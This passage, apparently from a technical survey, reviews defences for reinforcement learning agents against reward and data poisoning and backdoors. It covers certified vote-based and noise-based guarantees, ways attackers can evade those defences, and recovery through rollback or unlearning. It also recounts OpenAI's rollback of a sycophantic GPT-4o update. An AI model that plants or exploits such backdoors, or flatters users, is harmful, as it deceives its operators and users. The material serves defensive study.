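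The timing of the attack matters even more. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the attacker decides how to corrupt an episode before the agent draws its actions, but someone who edits a log sees the actions first. The low-corruption attacks described earlier exploit this by falsifying a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. Chen and colleagues measure an episode's corruption by the largest change the attacker has prepared for any action, whether or not the agent takes it. If the attacker has to commit in advance, it must prepare to penalize departures in every episode. C then grows in proportion to T, and the bound does not rule out a successful attack.

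Chen and colleagues give a second algorithm for an attacker who sees the learner's actions before choosing the corruption. Its regret bound is √T + C², which becomes useless once C reaches about √T, or 1,000 when T is a million episodes. The attacks of Rangi and colleagues need about that much corruption.

### Splitting the log and taking a vote

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) produced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning that an operator can compute. The method divides the trajectories in a log into groups, for example 50, and trains a separate policy on each group. A hash of each trajectory's own contents determines its group, so adding a false trajectory cannot move the true ones. In use, every policy votes for an action, and the action with the most votes is taken.

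Adding or deleting a trajectory affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose in some state 31 policies vote to wait, 14 to go forward and 5 to go back. The attacker wants the agent to go forward, so it switches as many votes as it can from "wait" to "go forward".

| Votes changed | Wait | Forward | Back | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 14 | 5 | Wait |
| 8 | 23 | 22 | 5 | Wait |
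| 9 | 22 | 23 | 5 | Forward |

The vote therefore withstands eight added or deleted trajectories. In general, the tolerance is half the gap in votes between the top two actions, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the new one may be assigned to a different group, so the same vote withstands only four replacements. The guarantee holds however extreme or well disguised the false trajectories are.

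With 50 policies, the tolerance cannot exceed 25 trajectories, however large the log is. That is 2.6% of a log of 976 trajectories but 0.025% of a log of 100,000. Dividing the log into more groups raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data.

The tolerance is lowest where the policies disagree. Wu and colleagues give an example in which six policies split three to three, so a single changed vote can alter the action. They suggest adding up votes over several recent states. In the example, the count over the last seven states is 36 to 6. One corrupted policy can now move seven votes, which narrows the 30-vote gap by 14, so the result survives two corrupted policies but not three.

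Adding up votes over several states helps only if the best action rarely changes from one moment to the next. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, doing so over four states slightly raised the clean score, from 11.0 to 11.7. It cut the score from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in a driving simulator.

COPA can also certify a minimum return. It finds the actions an attacker could cause in each state, follows every resulting course of the game, and takes the lowest return. This requires an environment with no randomness. The number of courses also grows so fast that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

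### Noise that limits each record's influence

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both restrictions with differential privacy, a technique developed to stop trained models from revealing personal data. It makes the result of training depend very little on any one record, so a single false record has very little effect.

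At each update, the learner draws a random sample of the data and computes how each record would change the network's parameters. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise in proportion to that length. The noise is large enough that a policy trained with a particular record is hard to distinguish from one trained without it. To protect against false trajectories, the learner applies the length limit to the combined change from each trajectory instead.

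The simpler of their two guarantees is

J′ ≥ e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

J is the average return after training on clean data, J′ is the average after poisoning, and b is the highest possible return. The number ε measures how much the poison can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. If J is 16, b is 30, δ is 0.001 and ε is 0.5, J′ is at least 9.7. The guaranteed minimum falls to half the clean return when ε is about 0.69. In the most basic form of the theory, ε grows in proportion to the number of changed records, so if each adds 0.01, the minimum is halved after 69 of them. More noise reduces how much each record adds to ε.

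The noise also makes the policy worse. For each game, Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies on two million transitions and compared the result with COPA. These figures are for DQN, and the last column is the average number of false trajectories that cannot change the chosen action.

| Game and method | Clean score | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no defence | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
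| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, no defence | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At about the same clean score, the noise method tolerated almost six times as many false trajectories as COPA in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. Those clean scores were about 15% to 20% lower than without a defence. On HalfCheetah, the three noise levels lowered the score from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4. Noise lowered the scores of another learning algorithm, C51, much more, from 389 to 103 in Breakout at the highest noise level.

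The main result is a guarantee that the return in Freeway drops by no more than 50% when up to 7.17% of trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The ratio of almost 900 in Freeway overstates the improvement. The Freeway log held 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them and a single trajectory is 0.1%, which means COPA's 0.008% must refer to a much larger log. COPA's figure also covers the first 400 steps of a game without randomness, while the new guarantee covers the average return over full games.

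A guarantee counted in trajectories is also better suited to an attacker who concentrates changes in a few of them. An attacker who scatters changes could touch most of the 976 trajectories by altering 1% of the transitions. Liu and colleagues have a separate guarantee for scattered changes. For the same minimum return, it covers about ten times as many single transitions as whole trajectories, so about 700 transitions instead of 70 trajectories. That is about 0.035% of the two million transitions, well below the 1% that the attack on rare sequences altered in other offline tasks.

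The guaranteed return is an average over the random noise in training, so a single trained policy could do worse. The guarantee also assumes normal play, so it does not cover cases where someone shows the agent a backdoor signal. The guarantees for single actions do cover states with such a signal, provided the operator calculates the tolerance for those states.

An operator rarely knows whether a log is clean, but the guarantee also holds when the learner trains on a log that may already be poisoned. If the resulting vote has a tolerance of eight, and poisoning added or deleted at most eight trajectories, a clean log would have led to the same action.

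### Defences that assume a rational attacker

The guarantees so far require a limit on the corruption but assume nothing about the attacker's aim. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) sets no limit on how much the attacker can change rewards, but assumes that it makes the smallest total change that lets its target policy beat every other policy by a chosen margin. The defender can use this assumption to work out which true rewards the attacker could have started from.

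Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and action B is worth 0.6, and an attacker wants B to appear better by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured as a straight-line distance, lowers A and raises B by 0.25 each, so the agent sees 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. A gap of exactly 0.1 is suspicious because it is the gap that the smallest successful attack would leave. The true rewards could be the ones shown, or A could be worth more and B less by the same unknown amount.

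The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over all these possibilities. If it takes each action half the time, the unknown amount cancels out and it earns 0.8 in every case. Without the defence, it would always choose B and earn 0.6. If nobody had attacked and B really were worth 0.85, the agent would earn 0.05 less with the defence than without it.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy always scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. They also show that in some environments it can do worse than the attacker's target policy. In a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the attacker's target scored −0.42 and the defended policy scored 0.03, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss.

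An attacker who knows about the defence can avoid it by changing the rewards more than the attack requires. If the agent expects a margin of 0.1 and the attacker makes B win by 0.3, the agent takes the gap as genuine and chooses B. The agent can allow for any margin up to some limit, but the attacker can exceed that limit. The defence also needs the complete table of poisoned rewards and exact transition probabilities.

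In Nika and colleagues' 2023 work on adaptive attackers, the defender learns which setting to use. In each round, the attacker picks an attack setting, such as the margin, and poisons the rewards. The defender picks its own setting, computes a policy and learns that policy's true score. It then shifts towards settings that have scored well. Over T rounds with D possible settings, its total score falls short of the best single setting's by at most about √(T D ln D). With ten settings and scores between 0 and 1, that is 0.48 per round over 100 rounds and 0.05 over 10,000, ignoring a constant. A second algorithm learns faster when the true rewards vary randomly around a fixed average and the attacker changes strategy smoothly.

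Each round requires a new policy, so 10,000 rounds would take almost six years at the pace of Cursor's Composer, which has a new version every five hours. The comparison is also with the best available setting, which may itself perform badly. Obtaining the true score is probably the hardest condition to meet. A robot's operator might measure it in a test area, but a news site's true score depends on the same clicks that the attacker falsifies.

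### Training against an attacker

The method in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* has no proven guarantee, but it can handle far more corruption in practice. The learner is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it works out how to do a new task from its recent actions and rewards. It was trained on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker that learned to mislead it. The training taught it to infer the right action from the poisoned record by giving it the correct answer each time.

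In the main test, the learner chose among five actions 500 times, and the attacker could change the reward in 40% of steps. The table gives the total reward lost. A learner choosing at random would lose about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against this learner | Random changes | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without that training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
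| Bandit method that trims extreme rewards | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

The training more than halved the loss from a deliberate attack, but made performance slightly worse when there was no attack. It did not help against random changes, where the simpler methods did slightly better.

An attacker that adjusted to the learner's behaviour during the test raised the loss to 88.1. Training against such attackers reduced this loss to 37.1 but raised the loss without an attack to 21.3. Resistance therefore depends on anticipating the right kind of attacker, a weakness that a proof is meant to remove.

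The method also needs someone to supply correct actions during training. When 30% of the supplied actions were second-best, the loss under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. In a small grid with two goals, the trained learner earned 242 under attack, compared with 144 for the untrained one. Without an attack, the trained learner earned less than the untrained one, 267 compared with 307.

### Do the guarantees reach a deep agent that keeps learning?

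None of these guarantees covers a deep agent that keeps learning from its own experience. The regret bounds come closest because they concern online learners, but they assume episodes that reset and either a small number of states or known linear features. An agent that sees camera images may never encounter exactly the same state twice, which makes S, the number of states in the bound, enormous. The bounds also apply to learners designed for the proofs, and common deep learners such as PPO and soft actor-critic explore differently.

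The bounds also assume that the true environment does not change, so any real change counts as corruption. If readers' interest in a story settles 0.05 below its original level, each later episode adds 0.05 to C. A million such episodes add 50,000, and the guarantee weakens accordingly, even without an attack.

Certificates work with deep networks, but they assume that a false record leaves the rest of the log unchanged. Suppose an operator uses COPA with 50 groups of trajectories and retrains every month, and an attacker adds five false trajectories in the first month. These cannot change a vote that tolerates five or more false trajectories, but they may change one that tolerates none. If they do, the agent acts differently in that state, and the next month's log accurately records the results, which go to all 50 groups. Many more than five trajectories then differ from what a clean agent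 would have logged, so the original count no longer limits the damage.

Differential privacy has the same problem, and its guarantee also weakens with every update on a record, because each one increases ε. An agent that keeps sampling from a replay buffer gradually loses its protection unless it adds more noise or stops sampling.

Parts of these methods could still help an agent that learns continually. An operator could check the margin of each vote while the agent is running. If 20 poisoned trajectories planted a backdoor, they could turn at most 20 of 50 votes when the signal appeared. A unanimous choice would then become 30 to 20, and the system could respond to the narrow margin by handing control to a person. It would also hand over control in difficult states where nothing is wrong, and the operator would have to train and run 50 networks.

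Liu and colleagues' trajectory-level training method adapts a technique from federated learning that limits each contributor's influence. A service could apply the same limit to all the records from one account. The guarantee would then depend on the number of dishonest accounts, however many records each one submitted. An attacker could still open more accounts. Liu and colleagues also tested their method only on fixed logs of games and robot tasks.

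## What can an operator do once poison has been found?

Suppose an agent updates every five hours, and its operator discovers false records three days after they entered the log. By then the agent has updated 14 times. The first update used the false records, and the other 13 used genuine records that the agent produced while following a poisoned policy. Each update also started from the previous one's parameters, so the 13 later versions were all built on an affected one.

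Deleting the false records does not change a model that has already learned from them, but it helps a learner that recomputes its estimates from the whole log, like the agent with actions A and B. Removing the eight forged records would bring A's average back to 1.0, because the 90 older true records are still there. If the agent had only just discovered A when the attack began, deletion would leave very little data about A, because the agent would hardly have tried it since.

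Genuine records collected after an attack can also mislead. Suppose a news site has 60 readers who prefer politics and 40 who prefer sport, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Readers click on 60% of the stories of the kind they like and 20% of the others, so on average they click on 44% of politics stories and 36% of sports stories. An attacker makes the agent show sport, and 40 of the politics readers stop coming. The 60 remaining readers click on 33% of politics stories and 47% of sports stories on average. A clean model trained on their genuine records would also choose sport, and replacing the poisoned model does not bring the lost readers back.

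### How much do the later logs matter?

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that ignoring a record's effect on later data could cause errors that grow exponentially with each round of training.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found a much smaller effect. They estimated the effect of removing groups of records from two rounds of training on simulated robots, then retrained to check their estimates. On one robot, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.191 when they ignored the effect on later data and 0.192 when they included it. On the other, it was 0.218 either way.

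This is weak evidence that an operator can ignore the later logs. Correlations of about 0.2 mean that neither estimate predicted the results well. Two rounds are also far fewer than 14, and these were ordinary records, not ones an attacker designed to change the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues say that the effect on later data may not always be small.

### Four ways to recover

| Option | What it removes | Main cost | What the operator must have kept |
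|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Everything the model has learned since, true or false | Three days of learning | A version saved before the attack, and the date of the first false record |
| Retrain from a clean point | The false records, and the later ones if the operator drops them too | Computing time, and new data to replace what was dropped | The same, plus the log, record identifiers and the version that produced each record |
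| Reweight the later logs | Some of the bias in which actions appear | Most of the data's statistical value | The acting version and the probability it gave each action |
| Unlearn the false records | Some or all of their influence on the parameters | Possible damage to the model | The false records, or similar examples |

Restoring an earlier version of the agent is usually the quickest response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flattering, though not because of an attack. The update reached all users on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. An agent that updates every five hours would go through four or five more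 updates during a rollback of that length unless the operator stopped it from learning first.

The operator also has to restore or clean everything else the poison reached, such as the replay buffer and any reference model used by a filter. Otherwise the old policy will start learning from the forged records again.

A clean version may no longer exist. In this example, an operator who keeps only the latest ten versions would lose the last clean one after 50 hours, almost a day before discovering the attack. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that attacks on physical systems often come to light weeks or months later, by which time the saved versions may have expired or the attacker may have corrupted them.

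Haider and colleagues compared several ways to repair poisoned neural networks that control car chargers and solar panels in a simulated power grid. One method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to make the network worse at reproducing the false records. The table shows how often each controller's outputs broke a physical limit.

| Controller | Outputs that broke a limit |
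|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.8% |
| Poisoned, no repair | 34.2% |
| Gradient ascent, then training on clean data | 18.7% |
| The same, with a penalty for breaking physical limits | 1.4% |
| Return to a clean version and repeat the lost training | 2.8% |
| Four models on separate data, with only the poisoned one retrained | 3.9% |
| Retraining from scratch | 0.9% |

Ordinary gradient ascent made the controllers forget the false records and restored most of their accuracy on clean data, but the controllers still broke physical limits far too often. An operator therefore has to test a repaired model for safety as well as accuracy. For the charger controller, returning to a clean version and repeating the training took two seconds, while the best form of gradient ascent took 38.

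These controllers' behaviour did not affect the data they learned from, so the clean data were still available for the repeat. An online agent's operator has to choose between keeping the 13 later batches, which preserves the bias, and dropping them, which loses almost three days of experience.

Liu and colleagues tested a similar method on unpoisoned agents. They returned to an earlier policy, removed the records they estimated to be harmful and retrained on the rest. On average, this method needed 42.8% fewer newly collected records than ordinary training to reach the same performance. But it went back at most five updates at a time, and they warn that in longer windows the records no longer match the policy learning from them.

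Reweighting corrects for part of this mismatch. The learner divides each record's weight by the probability that the acting policy assigned to the logged action, as MSN's Decision Service does, and multiplies it by the probability that a clean policy would have chosen that action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and a clean policy would choose A 95% of the time, but the poisoned one chose it 5% of the time. Each record of A then counts 19 times, and each record of B counts about 0.05 times. In a batch of 1,000 records, 50 records of A provide nearly all the evidence, and the batch is only about as informative as 55 ordinary records.

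These weights multiply over several steps. Ten choices of A in a row would have a weight of 19¹⁰, or about six trillion, so a single run could dominate the whole log. Any false record of A that the operator had missed would also count 19 times. If the poisoned policy never chose A, the log would have no records of A to reweight. On the news site, reweighting for the choice of story would not make up for the loss of the politics readers.

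### Does unlearning remove poison?

*Unlearning* methods try to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on certain records, without full retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of them under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. None removed every kind of poison from an image classifier and a small language model.

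Some methods worked well against particular attacks. When 2.5% of the images were poisoned to lower the classifier's overall accuracy, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. But this usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent helped against targeted poison, but under the general attack it reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

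Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, and in directions that clean data hardly affect. Their tests on simple linear models supported both explanations. Both also fit the earlier evidence that ordinary data do little to correct a backdoor.

Few operators will have a complete list of the poisoned records. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the poisoned records. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining from scratch fails when the operator misses some of them, because those records plant the backdoor again.

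Later results on removing backdoors are more encouraging. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated backdoors with little harm to the model, using only a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that removing one backdoor from a language model can suppress others. It proposes that developers plant and remove their own backdoors as a kind of vaccination, but notes that an attacker could design a backdoor different enough to survive. Unlearning can therefore work now, but its success still depends on the attack.

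*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) returns to a saved version of the model and trains it further without the deleted data. The resulting model is provably hard to distinguish from one that never saw those data. But *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the proof requires every training step to use the whole dataset. Training this way gave an accuracy of only about 4% on a standard image test.

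The operator's goal also matters. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates removing the influence of listed records from removing the behaviour those records represent. The two are the same only if the list includes every record of that behaviour. In the five-hourly example, perfectly removing the false records' direct influence would still leave whatever the agent learned from the 13 later batches.

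The simplest approach for reinforcement learners is to give the unwanted experience low or random rewards and continue training. *TrajDeleter* (2024), which studies offline learners, warns that this can make the policy unstable. In *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023), an agent in a small grid learned to do badly on a chosen trajectory while still doing well on others. An operator recovering from poison instead needs an agent that acts well in the affected situations.

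Shi and Wang (2026) come closer to this in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*. They trained a language-model agent on simulated household tasks to avoid particular sequences of actions while still completing the tasks. On one type of task, exact repeats of those sequences fell from 33.9% to 1.4%, while the success rate fell only from 91.5% to 88.4%. Gradient ascent also stopped the repeats but reduced the success rate to 0.9%.

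Shi and Wang motivate their work with a poisoned sequence that has one harmful action hidden among useful ones. They measure forgetting by exact repeats and overall similarity, so an agent could appear to have forgotten the sequence by changing an unimportant step while keeping the harmful one. A test for poison would have to check for the harmful action itself.

Attackers can also exploit deletion. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes a backdoor in offline learners that activates only after the operator deletes certain records on request, so a model needs testing both before and after a deletion.

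In the example, the safest course is to stop the agent's learning, restore its last clean version, and retrain it without the false records or the 13 batches that followed. Unlearning makes more sense as a temporary measure, or when no clean version is left.

### What the log must already contain

The operator needs an identifier for each record and a list of the records used in each update to trace how far the poison has spread. With these, the operator can find the first update that used a false record, and every policy version descended from that update is suspect. If each record also includes the policy version that produced it, the operator can find all the experience that suspect versions generated.

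Timestamps are a poor substitute because feedback can arrive hours after the action, and several versions may be running at once. An operator with only timestamps would have to go back further to be safe and throw away more good data.

Reweighting also requires the probability of each action. Hu and colleagues list this probability among the values that PPO stores with every record, but PPO discards old experience, so the operator would have to save these values separately.

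Saving every version takes storage space. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an update every five hours produces 1,752 versions a year, or about 25 terabytes. To resume training exactly, an operator must also save other data, such as the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters). An operator could keep every version for a month and only one a week after that, but would then have to repeat up to 34 updates if an attack were discovered late. The copies also need protection from the attacker, because a hash can show that a saved version has changed but cannot restore it.

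### Limiting the damage before release

An operator can hold new records for a few days before training on them. If every batch waits three days, each update learns from data collected by a version of the agent about 14 updates old. If the agent instead waits for each batch to clear before collecting the next, it makes about two updates a week rather than 34.

Jackson and colleagues mention no such delay for Composer. They avoid training on data from older versions of the model because it makes learning harder and can reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

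Holding data back is useful only if something exposes the poison in the meantime, such as a customer disputing an order or an account showing a suspicious pattern over several days. If the operator would notice the poison only from the agent's behaviour, the delay postpones both the harm and the discovery.

Tests on trusted tasks can catch a bad version before release, and Cursor runs such tests on every update. Small losses are hard to detect, though. If an agent succeeds at 80% of tasks, the operator must run each version on about 12,800 tasks for a drop of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. Slow poisoning can also go undetected. An attack that lowers the success rate by half a point per update would pass a one-point limit at each of 14 updates and lower the rate by seven points in total, so the operator should compare each new version with a fixed older one as well as with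 the previous one. Trusted tasks also go out of date. When users' needs change, the right update may score worse on the old tests, and the operator may block it.

Tests also have to measure the right thing. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. The other tests and a small user trial gave good results, so OpenAI released the update. The company has since said it will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results are good.

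Releasing a version in stages limits how many people it can harm. OpenAI completed its rollout of the GPT-4o update within two days, before the problem was clear. But staging also slows learning. If a new version receives 10% of the traffic, a batch that normally takes two hours to collect takes 20. Smaller batches would not easily fix this, because Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large ones to compensate for the noisy signal from users.

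An operator could also keep a small share of users on a fixed older version. An attacker could still send false reports through those users' accounts, but the poisoned policy would not have chosen the actions in their records. With 5% of traffic set aside and 1,000 records per batch, about 650 of the 13,000 later records in the example would come from the clean version. However, those users would get none of the improvements the agent learns.
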